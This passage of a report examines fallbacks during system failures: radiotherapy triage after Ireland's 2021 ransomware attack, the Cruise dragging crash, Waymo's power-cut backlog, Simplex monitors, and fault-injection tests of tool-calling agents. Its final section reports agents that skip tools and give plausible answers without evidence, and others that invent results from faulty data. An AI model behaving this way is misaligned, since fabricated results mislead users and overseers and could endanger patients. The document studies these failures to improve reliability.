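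The centres therefore built a list of people in treatment from calls to new helplines, publicised in national media and on the HSE's website. Staff asked each caller how many sessions they had had. They also phoned family doctors for copies of hospital letters, retrieved notes from team meetings, and searched confidential waste containers for discarded paperwork.

This was resourceful, but the centres still could not apply the completeness rule. Someone who had missed the news would not have been on the list, and the centres had nothing to check the list against until they recovered their data.

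The centres already had two useful arrangements from the COVID-19 pandemic. A national radiotherapy team that had met regularly since the pandemic began now met every day. An agreement from January 2021 let public hospitals use private ones during COVID surges, and officials extended it to cover the attack. Private radiotherapy clinics, which the attack had not affected, took emergency patients immediately.

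Moving a patient was slow, however, because the new clinic had to rescan the patient, outline the tumour again and write a new plan, sometimes with little knowledge of the original one. The team wrote a risk assessment form for these transfers so that doctors could weigh the danger of planning with missing information against the danger of a longer gap in treatment. To free staff for this work, the centres cancelled all their radiotherapy outpatient appointments, both for new patients and for check-ups, which created a backlog.

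### Who can wait, and for how long

The Irish team decided which patients to treat first using categories that British doctors had written for much smaller disruptions, such as a broken machine or a bank holiday. The reasoning, set out in the Royal College of Radiologists' *The timely delivery of radical radiotherapy* (2019), is that tumour cells keep dividing between sessions, so a longer course has more cells to kill. In mathematical models, an uncompensated one-day gap lowers the chance of controlling some fast-growing tumours by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. The College could not identify a safe length of gap.

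It sorts patients by how fast their tumours grow and by whether the treatment aims at a cure:

| Category | Patients | How late the course may finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment aims to cure a fast-growing tumour, such as squamous cancer of the head and neck or cervix | No more than two days |
| 2 | Treatment aims to cure a slower-growing tumour, such as breast or prostate cancer | No more than two days where possible. Beyond five days, the hospital must compensate |
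| 3 | Treatment aims to relieve symptoms | Timing is less critical, but a long gap may need compensation, particularly beyond seven days |

A department passes the College's audit if at least 95% of patients in each of categories 1 and 2 finish treatment within two days of the planned date. This target measures the department's performance and doesn't make a longer delay acceptable for the other 5%, each of whom still needs a doctor to decide what to do.

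The limits apply to the finishing date, not the number of sessions missed. If a patient misses two sessions and the hospital treats her on the next two Saturdays, she finishes on time. The College prefers that hospitals move patients to a matching machine on the same day. Failing that, a hospital can treat at weekends, or twice a day with at least six hours between sessions. Raising the dose ranks below these options because it can also damage healthy tissue.

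### Two slots, five patients

Suppose that on Thursday morning a department has two free slots on its only working machine, and five patients need a session. The table shows how many days late each patient's course would finish if no further sessions were lost.

| Patient | Reason for treatment | Category | Days late if treated today | Days late if sent home today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Throat cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
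| B | Cervical cancer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Bladder cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | Breast cancer, five-week course | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| E | Pain from cancer in a bone | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A and C get the slots, because one more missed day would take either of them past the limit. B can wait until Friday and still finish within two days of the planned date. D has already passed the two-day target but not the five-day point at which the hospital must compensate, and E has the most days left. The College doesn't say how to choose between patients in the same category. Sorting them by days left is one reasonable method.

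On Friday, A, B and C will all be at the limit, and if there are still only two slots, one of them will go over, however the list is ordered. The ranking is useful partly because it lets the department see this on Thursday, which leaves a day to arrange to run the machine on Saturday or to ring another hospital.

The order could also change if the cancer in E's bone is pressing on her spinal cord, because she may then need treatment at once, whatever her category. The Irish team gave emergencies top priority along with category 1, and a clinician has to identify which patients are emergencies.

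The department could write the rule down like this:

> No category 1 patient misses a session if that would make the course finish more than two days late, unless a named oncologist has agreed and recorded how the hospital will compensate for the missed session.

This is a minimum safe behaviour in clinical terms. A clerk can apply it on paper, or a program as a hard constraint, using only the patient's category, the number of sessions prescribed, the number given and the planned finishing date.

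### When the rule itself changes

Patient C's case shows how a coded version of the rule can go out of date. The 2019 edition puts bladder cancer in category 2. In a later notice on its *Timely Delivery of Radical Radiotherapy* web page, the College told hospitals to treat it as category 1 until a new edition appeared. The notice gave 2023 as the expected date for that edition, but another College page, *Future clinical oncology publications*, gives 2026. A program with the 2019 table would give both slots to the category 1 patients, A and B, and send C home. It would report no error, because every entry would match the published guideline.

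The consultation draft of the new edition, *Management of unscheduled radiotherapy treatment interruptions*, formally reclassifies bladder cancer. Its summary of category 1 also says treatment must not run more than two days over "for more than 95% of this group". Read literally, that would let 95% of patients run more than two days over. The 2019 edition makes the intended meaning clear, and any oncologist would understand it. But a programmer or language model that turned the draft's sentence directly into code could produce a check that almost never fails.

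The draft also sets conditions on the remedies. It generally advises against two sessions in one day if the patient also has chemotherapy that day, and urges caution if the individual doses are large. A validator that checked only for the six-hour interval would pass a repair that a doctor would reject. Hospitals should therefore have a clinician approve the coded rules, and review them whenever the guidance changes.

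### How the ranking worked in practice

The Irish centres restarted at different speeds, partly because they used different machines and software. Flavin and colleagues report the gaps in working days:

| Centre | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin (three sites) | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6, including children |
| Galway | Median 6, range 4 to 9 | Median 8, range 7 to 8 |
| Cork | Median 6, range 6 to 17 | Median 10, range 6 to 13 |

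The typical category 1 patient returned to treatment first everywhere, so the ranking had an effect. But at least one category 1 patient in Cork waited 17 working days, longer than any category 2 patient there. Flavin and colleagues don't explain why. The patient may have had an unusual treatment that was hard to replan, in which case being first in the queue would not have helped much.

After the restart, the centres treated patients six days a week, so a six-day gap didn't necessarily delay the end of a course by six days. A patient with four weeks left could recover four of six missed sessions and finish about two days late, but a patient in the final week could recover only one. This is why patients near the end of treatment were, as Flavin and colleagues note, the hardest to compensate.

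For many of the others, physicists calculated an extra dose of about 2 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), roughly one ordinary session. This fits the College's figures. Early estimates for head and neck cancers suggest regrowth cancels 0.5 to 0.74 gray for each day of delay, so a course that finishes three days late would need about 1.5 to 2.2 gray more. But the formulas weren't designed for gaps as long as some of these, and Flavin and colleagues say they don't know how the interruption affected patients' chances.

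### Four months to recover

All five centres were treating patients again by 30 May, 11 working days after the attack. By 8 June they had begun scanning new patients and were running at half their normal capacity. Reliable access to stored images took four months to restore, and until then staff carried scans on discs.

The rest of the health service recovered over a similar period, as PwC's figures show:

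| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% |

Luck played a large part in the recovery. On 20 May, the attackers posted a key that unlocked the files, although the Irish government had refused to pay. The HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC considers it highly likely that some data would have been lost for good without the key. Even with the key, each system had to meet a set of security requirements before it could rejoin the network. In December, staff were still matching temporary paper records to the right patients. The surgery plan later in this report also has to allow for that work.

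Ordinary backups may not be available when a hospital needs them. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* points out that copies of whole applications can also be infected, or that security staff may quarantine them. Flavin and colleagues recommend a much simpler backup, a list of the patients currently in treatment, stored outside the department's own systems. They also suggest that patients keep a record of their sessions. A nightly printout with each patient's phone number, category, sessions given and planned finishing date would have saved the Irish centres days of piecing this information together, and it would be just as useful if a booking agent failed.

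### What is known about harm to patients

There is no reliable count of the patients harmed by the Irish attack. PwC found too little data, partly because of the backlog of paper records and partly because COVID-19 and staff shortages were also delaying care. A systematic review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, covers five Irish patients whose interrupted radiotherapy lowered their calculated chance of tumour control. It also describes clinicians in other attacks who had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. These cases show how an attack could harm patients but don't establish how often that happened.

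In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because a hospital under attack turns new patients away and those it still admits may be sicker than usual. Among these patients, deaths in hospital rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. That is a large increase, but the estimate is rough because it is based on a few dozen extra deaths, and claims data can't show which lost system was responsible.

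In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) used internet scans to see which hospital services stopped responding. It found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals that could be scanned, and more than 200 of the affected services directly supported patient care. The scans can't show whether patients were harmed or whether staff had a workaround. CrowdStrike disputed the findings because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software.

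Neither American study would count a patient who stayed at home because the hospital had lost the appointment. These are the patients a booking agent's failure is most likely to harm, so the evidence on outages probably misses much of the relevant harm. The VA's cases suggest that this harm would be discovered months later and one patient at a time, if at all.

### What US rules ask hospitals to prepare

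HIPAA, the federal law on health information, requires US hospitals to plan for outages. Its contingency rule requires plans for backing up data, restoring it, and continuing critical work in an emergency. The rule also covers testing these plans, but it has traditionally given hospitals some freedom to document a reasonable alternative to testing.

The SAFER guides, a set of federal checklists for electronic health records, are more practical. The 2025 guide on contingency planning recommends a read-only copy of the record, paper forms for essential tasks, and drills. In Ireland, a read-only copy on an isolated computer would have shown the centres which patients they were treating. Drills might have revealed that the phones depended on the same network as everything else.

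These measures suit an agent that has stopped responding, but they don't deal well with one that keeps running and makes mistakes. HIPAA's contingency rule covers events that damage systems holding patient data, such as fire, vandalism, system failure and natural disaster. A lawyer might argue that an agent that books patients into the wrong clinic is a system failure, but the rule doesn't require hospitals to look for such failures. Paper forms and read-only copies likewise help only after someone has decided to stop relying on the computer.

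A hospital could close part of this gap by deciding in advance who may declare an agent "down" while it is still running, and on what evidence. An unexplained difference in the daily count of patients would be a sensible trigger. Within about two and a half hours of the first report, the HSE's specialists switched off systems that still worked, because they judged that leaving them on was more dangerous. A night manager who suspects a booking agent is faulty needs the same authority, without having to prove the fault first.

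The read-only copy also preserves the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent begins putting category 1 patients in category 2 on Monday, and a radiographer notices on Thursday. Wednesday night's copy contains three days of wrong categories. Sunday night's copy has the right categories but lacks every booking made since. To rebuild the list, staff would need Sunday's copy and a log of every later change, showing whether the agent or a person made it.

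## Driverless cars: stopping as the fallback

A hospital that distrusts its booking agent can switch it off and take an hour to decide what to do next. A driverless car moving at 20 mph has to respond immediately, so engineers have to build the fallback into the car. They have also defined more explicitly than hospitals have what a failed system must still achieve.

### The minimal risk condition

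When a driverless car can't or shouldn't finish its trip, the goal is to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the levels of driving automation.

The right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder, while a slow shuttle in a town with a damaged forward lidar (a laser scanner) might stop immediately. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk remaining in a minimal risk condition need not be minimal, despite the name. The definition also sets no time limit, although a car that is safe in a traffic lane for one minute may not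 be safe there for twenty.

The level of automation determines who must bring the car to this condition. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives or supervises constantly and deals with any failure. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 3 car may pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder, but Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that being able to do this only in some circumstances doesn't make it Level 4. A Level 4 system must always manage without a person in the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system must do so wherever a human could drive. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4.

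The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. The regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

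The regulation requires manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and monitor their cars on the road (UN News, 2026). According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on these duties and on each manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe than on pass-or-fail tests.

The UN text uses "mitigated risk condition", a weaker and therefore more accurate term. But SAE commented in April that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other road users on the way to a stop (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). In September, British officials still listed as open questions how to define the condition and what duties a manufacturer has after a car reaches it.

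### How a Cruise car came to drag a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was approaching in that lane with nobody on board. It braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with one wheel and stopped. Roughly a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

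Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car pulled over because it was designed to do so after the kind of collision its software had identified.

After any collision, the software estimated what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact was. If the front of the car hit a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay put. A side impact called for a milder response, so the car would move to the outermost lane and stop there.

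The software located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

Even then, the car had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

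The software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so losing track of what the object was didn't matter at this stage. Cruise had made the car cautious about what it might have hit, but had not allowed for uncertainty about where the impact was.

Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Exponent's finding about the side impact is still credible because it reflects badly on its client, Cruise. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the same explanation. Exponent's view that the first collision may have been unavoidable deserves more caution.

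### Why the car eventually stopped

The crash supports the idea that a fallback chosen from a faulty picture of the world will be faulty too. But another fallback ended the dragging, even though the software still had not recognised that anyone was under the car.

Cruise had defined five degraded states, which Exponent reproduces:

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
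| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car was in none of these states before the crash. As it dragged the woman, her body resisted and a wheel began to slip. About six seconds after the impact, the software detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. It entered a degraded state, and the car stopped three seconds later. Without that detection, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the investigation that Koopman analysed.

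The wheel check worked because it used wheel-speed sensors and did not depend on the map or the pedestrian's tracked position. A fallback triggered by separate evidence can work despite the original fault. Here the separation was partly luck, because the degraded states were meant for malfunctions in the car, not for a person underneath it.

They also rank only what the car can still do, so they don't cover a fully working car that has misread its surroundings. ISO (2024), an international standard for these manoeuvres, has a similar gap. It specifies how a car should carry out the stop, but excludes how the car detects a failure and how it decides to begin the manoeuvre, the decision Cruise's car got wrong. The standard leaves these out because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers.

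### When to move and when to wait

A designer who can't guarantee an accurate picture can still choose the fallback that does less harm if the picture is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that a person is trapped under the car, *H* the harm of dragging them, and *C* the harm of blocking the lane until somebody has looked. Moving immediately makes sense only if

*q* × *H* < *C*.

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay put unless the chance that moving would drag someone is below 1 in 10,000. Software that has just detected a collision with a possible pedestrian can rarely establish that the chance is that low.

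Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move so soon because people had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. If so, the company reduced a frequent, visible nuisance but accepted the risk of a rare and much worse harm.

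The handover to people also went badly. Remote staff could see and hear what was happening, but there is no sign that they called the emergency services; a bystander did. The recordings the car sent in the first few minutes showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor, and the dragging did not come up clearly in its crisis discussion until 3:45 the next morning. An automatic incident report for a booking agent could mislead people in the same way if it covered the original fault but not what the fallback did next.

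Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and reported that its update would have kept the car stationary that night. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The update fixes this mistake, but other errors in how the software interprets the car's surroundings could still lead to a harmful manoeuvre.

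### When every Waymo asked for help at once

Waiting for a person works only if one is available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stalled in the streets.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends staff a request to confirm the safest choice. On the day the article describes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

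Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, while reporters put more emphasis on the cars. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

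The 7,000 successful crossings show that most cars could handle a dark signal, but Waymo's statement doesn't include enough information to tell how many got stuck. It omits how many requests the cars sent, how many staff were working and how long the cars waited.

A made-up example shows how quickly shared help can run out. Suppose 800 cars share ten staff, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can give 1,200 answers an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once every four hours. That makes only 200 requests an hour, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the team is too large.

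Now suppose that in a power cut each car drives for only 7.5 minutes before it needs another answer. The team can still give only 20 answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets one every 40 minutes on average. It drives for 7.5 of those minutes and is stopped for the other 32.5. At any moment about 650 cars are stopped, many of them at junctions.

Doubling the staff would still leave 500 cars stopped. Answering every car immediately would take about 50 staff, who would have almost nothing to do on other days. If each car sent a question only once an hour, the original ten staff could cope. Reducing the number of questions is much cheaper than hiring people for an event that may happen once in several years.

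Waymo chose this approach. It said that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, and that it was now giving every car information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The change to the cars should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, and Waymo's statement gives no evidence on whether the cars' unaided decisions are as safe.

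Waymo could also have limited the harm by specifying what a car does when no answer comes. For example, a car might park at the nearest safe place after waiting two minutes, and dispatchers might stop sending cars into an area once the queue passes a set length. Regulators are only beginning to address this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper for a UN meeting in October 2026 raises the possibility of rules for how a car must perform when expected remote support isn't available. The US road safety agency is considering guidance on remote assistance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

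Hospitals can make the same mistake when they share one on-call clerk between several clinics. If all the clinics use the same model, their requests for help won't be independent, so an average month is a poor guide to how many clerks the hospital needs during an outage.

### The Simplex architecture

Cruise's car and Waymo's fleet both had fallbacks, but their designers had not ensured that each fallback would start in time and on good information. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed the Simplex architecture as a general solution to the timing problem. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

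Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast sorting program that may contain errors is backed up by a slow one that is proven correct. A guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program. The radiotherapy validator, with a tested heuristic to take over from ChatGPT, would work in much the same way.

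A moving vehicle is harder, because often nobody can check whether a steering command is correct before carrying it out. Sha's monitor instead allows a command if the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the limits that a simpler backup can handle. That backup uses control rules from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. More recent work, including Phan (2019) and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), applies the same pattern to neural networks.

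### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of situations in which the simple controller can still keep the system safe if it takes over now. In hospital scheduling, it would be the days on which a clerk could still rebook the patient before her deadline. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the system leaves this region, which may be well before anything visibly goes wrong.

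Take a car whose simple controller does nothing except brake. The distance it needs is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the deceleration. The car is in the recoverable region only if the obstacle is farther away than *d*.

Exponent's figures show how quickly a car can leave that region. It calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the woman only by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when it was 6.55 metres away and travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second). A delay of 0.28 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared are plausible values, and they give

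*d* = 8.2 × 0.28 + 8.2² / 16 ≈ 6.5 metres,

which is very close to the distance available. The software actually sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. By then the car had sped up to 19.1 mph and needed about 7 metres to stop, but had only about 2. The brakes took just 0.5 mph off its speed before the impact. A monitor that waited for the collision detector would have switched with no distance left at all.

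The woman had only just landed in the driverless car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, so even a perfect monitor would have had almost no time to react. To be able to stop in time, the car would have had to slow down before she landed there. At 10 mph, it would have needed only about 2.5 metres to stop. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the driverless car did, and the driverless car's sensors were tracking both her and the Nissan, but Koopman notes that the car gently accelerated after that first collision.

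Exponent concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the last moment to brake. The redactions make it difficult to tell how Exponent reached this conclusion.

The monitor also needs a margin for its own delays. If it checks every tenth of a second, a car at 18.4 mph travels another 0.8 metres between checks. It has to switch at about 7.3 metres, because the next check may be too late. The drawback is that a cautious monitor will sometimes brake for a person who would have stayed on the pavement.

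### What Simplex can't guarantee

Sha's guarantee depends on conditions that engineers have to verify. The capable controller must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed could occur. Waymo's remote staff were also a fallback, but they did not respond on time.

It can also be hard to find a simple controller that is safe everywhere. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was after its first stop, but in San Francisco's power cut, stopped cars were part of the problem. Proving that the brakes will stop the car within 7 metres is much easier than proving that stopping is the right thing to do.

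The monitor also needs reliable information about the situation. If Cruise's monitor had used the same tracked position as the rest of the software, it would have calculated the distance to a person from the wrong position. Sha's sorting program avoids this problem because the guard can read the list directly, whereas a car has only estimates from its sensors.

A booking system falls somewhere between the two. Ordinary code can read the calendar exactly and count the days until a patient's deadline, but the deadline is only as reliable as the urgency assigned to the case. This is another reason to leave the assignment of urgency to a clinician.

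## Tool faults injected on purpose: what agents do when calls fail

Waymo found out how its cars coped with a citywide power cut when one happened. Engineers can often learn how a system copes before a real failure by using fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and watching what happens. Some companies do this to live services, but a hospital would need to use a copy of its booking system, because a fault in the live one could make a patient lose an appointment.

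A natural place to inject faults is between an agent and its tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting them to outside software such as calendars and databases. The agent sends a structured request to a program called an MCP server, which runs the tool and returns a result or an error. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* describes MCP-Injector, a program that sits on this path and can pass a reply through unchanged, alter it or withhold it, without modifying the agent or the tool.

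### Six faults and how long they last

MCP-Injector can cause six kinds of fault. The booking examples below are illustrations. The last column gives each fault's share of the mix in the experiment.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Example in a booking system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | A reply with one character changed in about 8% of its words | 9:10 becomes 9:40 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about 35% of its words replaced | The wrong surgeon's name | 13.7% |
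| Invalid output | The wrong type of data | A single number instead of a list of free slots | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | An error message | "Access denied" | 71.2% |
| Delay | The right reply, 30 seconds late | A slow calendar | 1.5% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, however long it waits | A diary that never answers | 8.2% |

Faults also differ in persistence, or how long they last. A permanent fault affects every later call until somebody repairs the cause, as when an administrator has revoked the agent's password. A transient fault, such as a brief network failure, soon passes. An intermittent fault comes and goes. Persistence matters because one retry may be enough for a transient fault, but retrying won't restore a revoked password.

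To choose the mix of faults, the researchers collected 57,240 threads in which developers had reported problems with, or proposed changes to, 1,774 open-source MCP projects. A language model sorted the threads by type of fault and persistence, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand as a check. About 14,800 threads described failures. In the final mix, 91% of the faults were permanent.

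Tools in daily use probably don't fail in these proportions. People rarely report a fault that disappears when they try again, so the threads overrepresent lasting faults. The researchers therefore call their mix a stress profile.

The test was harsher than that name suggests. MCP-Injector usually selected one fault at the agent's first call, and if that fault was permanent, it affected every later call to every tool. Only nine of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, so most runs came close to a total outage, in which switching to another tool couldn't help.

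### Results from 1,350 runs

The researchers gave 25 tasks to two of OpenAI's open-weight models, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. They ran each model in three agent frameworks, the software that passes tool results back to the model and controls when it stops. They tested each combination under three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing everything through unchanged, and with MCP-Injector adding faults. They ran each task three times under each condition, for a total of 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini, an older language model, scored the completed runs out of 10.

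Faults cut the average score for completing the task by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Yet 420 of the 450 runs with faults (93%) still finished, compared with 441 of 450 (98%) when MCP-Injector changed nothing. A dashboard that counted only finished runs would have missed most of the drop in quality.

The loss depended heavily on the task. Scores fell 19% on unit conversion, because the models could do the arithmetic without the tool, and 97% on a task that needed live data about computer games. A booking agent would be closer to the games task, because it needs the current operating room schedule, which the model can't know from training.

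The score is a poor measure of graceful degradation, however. In one run, the agent told the user that a map search wasn't working and offered to try another approach. It scored zero on every measure. In a hospital, that would be much better than an invented answer. The researchers' classes of behaviour are more informative:

| Class | What happened | Share of runs with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Partial degradation | The agent finished, but with much poorer work | 56% |
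| Unaffected | The work was about as good as usual | 7% to 19%, depending on model and framework |
| Non-completion | The run crashed or reached a limit on time or steps | 6.7% |
| Tool bypass | The agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from the tool | 6.0% |
| Graceful degradation or catastrophic completion | The agent admitted the problem and offered an alternative, or finished with nothing useful | Roughly 12% to 24% for the two together |

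Agents bypassed a tool in 27 runs. In one, the agent converted units from memory without calling the converter and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Faults weren't the main cause, because 21 runs bypassed a tool when MCP-Injector changed nothing. An agent with this habit could offer a patient a slot without opening the calendar, with or without an outage. The missing calendar lookup would be visible in a log of tool calls.

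The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. Size may still matter, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction and both models belong to one family. The frameworks differed somewhat more, with LangChain losing the least, but they also made different numbers of tool calls and so were exposed to different numbers of faults. The researchers treat the difference between frameworks as suggestive.

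### Treating permanent faults as if they will pass

The researchers also read the larger model's written reasoning in the one framework that recorded it at every planning step. The model did not correctly distinguish a permanent fault from a transient one in any of the traces they examined. It typically treated the failure as the result of a badly phrased request, then changed a detail and tried again, or tried a similar tool. The longest series was 12 consecutive retries of one failing tool.

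After 1,302 faulty calls, the agent's next step was a different tool in 57% of cases, a final answer in 22% and the same tool in 21%. This pattern is weaker than the researchers' claim that agents universally treat failures as transient. One agent wrote "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data", but kept trying until it ran out of turns. So the problem is partly diagnosis and partly that nothing made this agent act on its correct suspicion.

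Repeated failure is itself evidence of persistence. Suppose four in five faults are transient, and each retry of a transient fault has a 50% chance of working. After three failed retries, the chance that the fault is permanent is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³) = 2/3.

Ordinary code can stop the agent after three failed calls, so the decision to stop needn't depend on the model's diagnosis. The next section returns to how to set this limit.

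Persistent retrying wastes time, but it may not be the most dangerous response. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times invented an answer in 7% of runs and failed honestly in 82%. Those that retried at most once invented an answer in 21%. The retries may not have caused the honesty, because an unmistakable error probably encourages both.

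### Do stronger models cope better?

Other tests published in 2026 only partly agree. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tasks had another route to the answer, and more capable agents did recover more often. Llama-3.1-8B recovered correctly in 19% of runs with faults, compared with 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for DeepSeek-V4. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still invented answers in 19% of runs, about as often as the much weaker Llama-3.1-70B.

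The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused permission, agents invented an answer in 15% of runs. When it returned incomplete or distorted data that still looked valid, they did so in 38%. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. MCP-Injector's experiment left out shortened replies, so it probably missed one of the worst faults for a booking agent, because if a calendar returns only half of Thursday's operations, the time slots of the missing ones look free.

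Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Across six models, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. They also reported problems in 27% of cases where the call had worked. Models with extra reasoning noticed faults about 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often, but did not recover more often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so these differences may not hold for reasoning models in general.

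Newer models can also make the opposite mistake and give up too soon. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on explicit errors. When a tool had reached its request limit and returned an error message with only the advice to wait before retrying, the models gave up in 89% to 99% of trials, even though the same call would have worked immediately. When the message named the call to repeat, the models recovered in 88% of trials on average.

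The contrast was sharper for expired logins. When the error message stated only the cause, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each recovered in about three-quarters of trials. When it also included an instruction to run a command in a terminal, which the agents didn't have, GPT-5.5 recovered in 58% of trials and Astra in 6%. Astra usually left the user to fix the login, although it could have logged in again itself.

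Xu and Wu count this as failure, but it may be acceptable for a hospital if the request reaches somebody who is at work. Their results also suggest that rewording error messages would be an easy improvement, since hospitals often control the wording in their own tools. A message such as "The surgeon's diary is down. Add this patient to the clerk's list" gives the agent a step it can take. Ordinary code should still check that the patient is on the list, because even a well-worded message didn't work every time.

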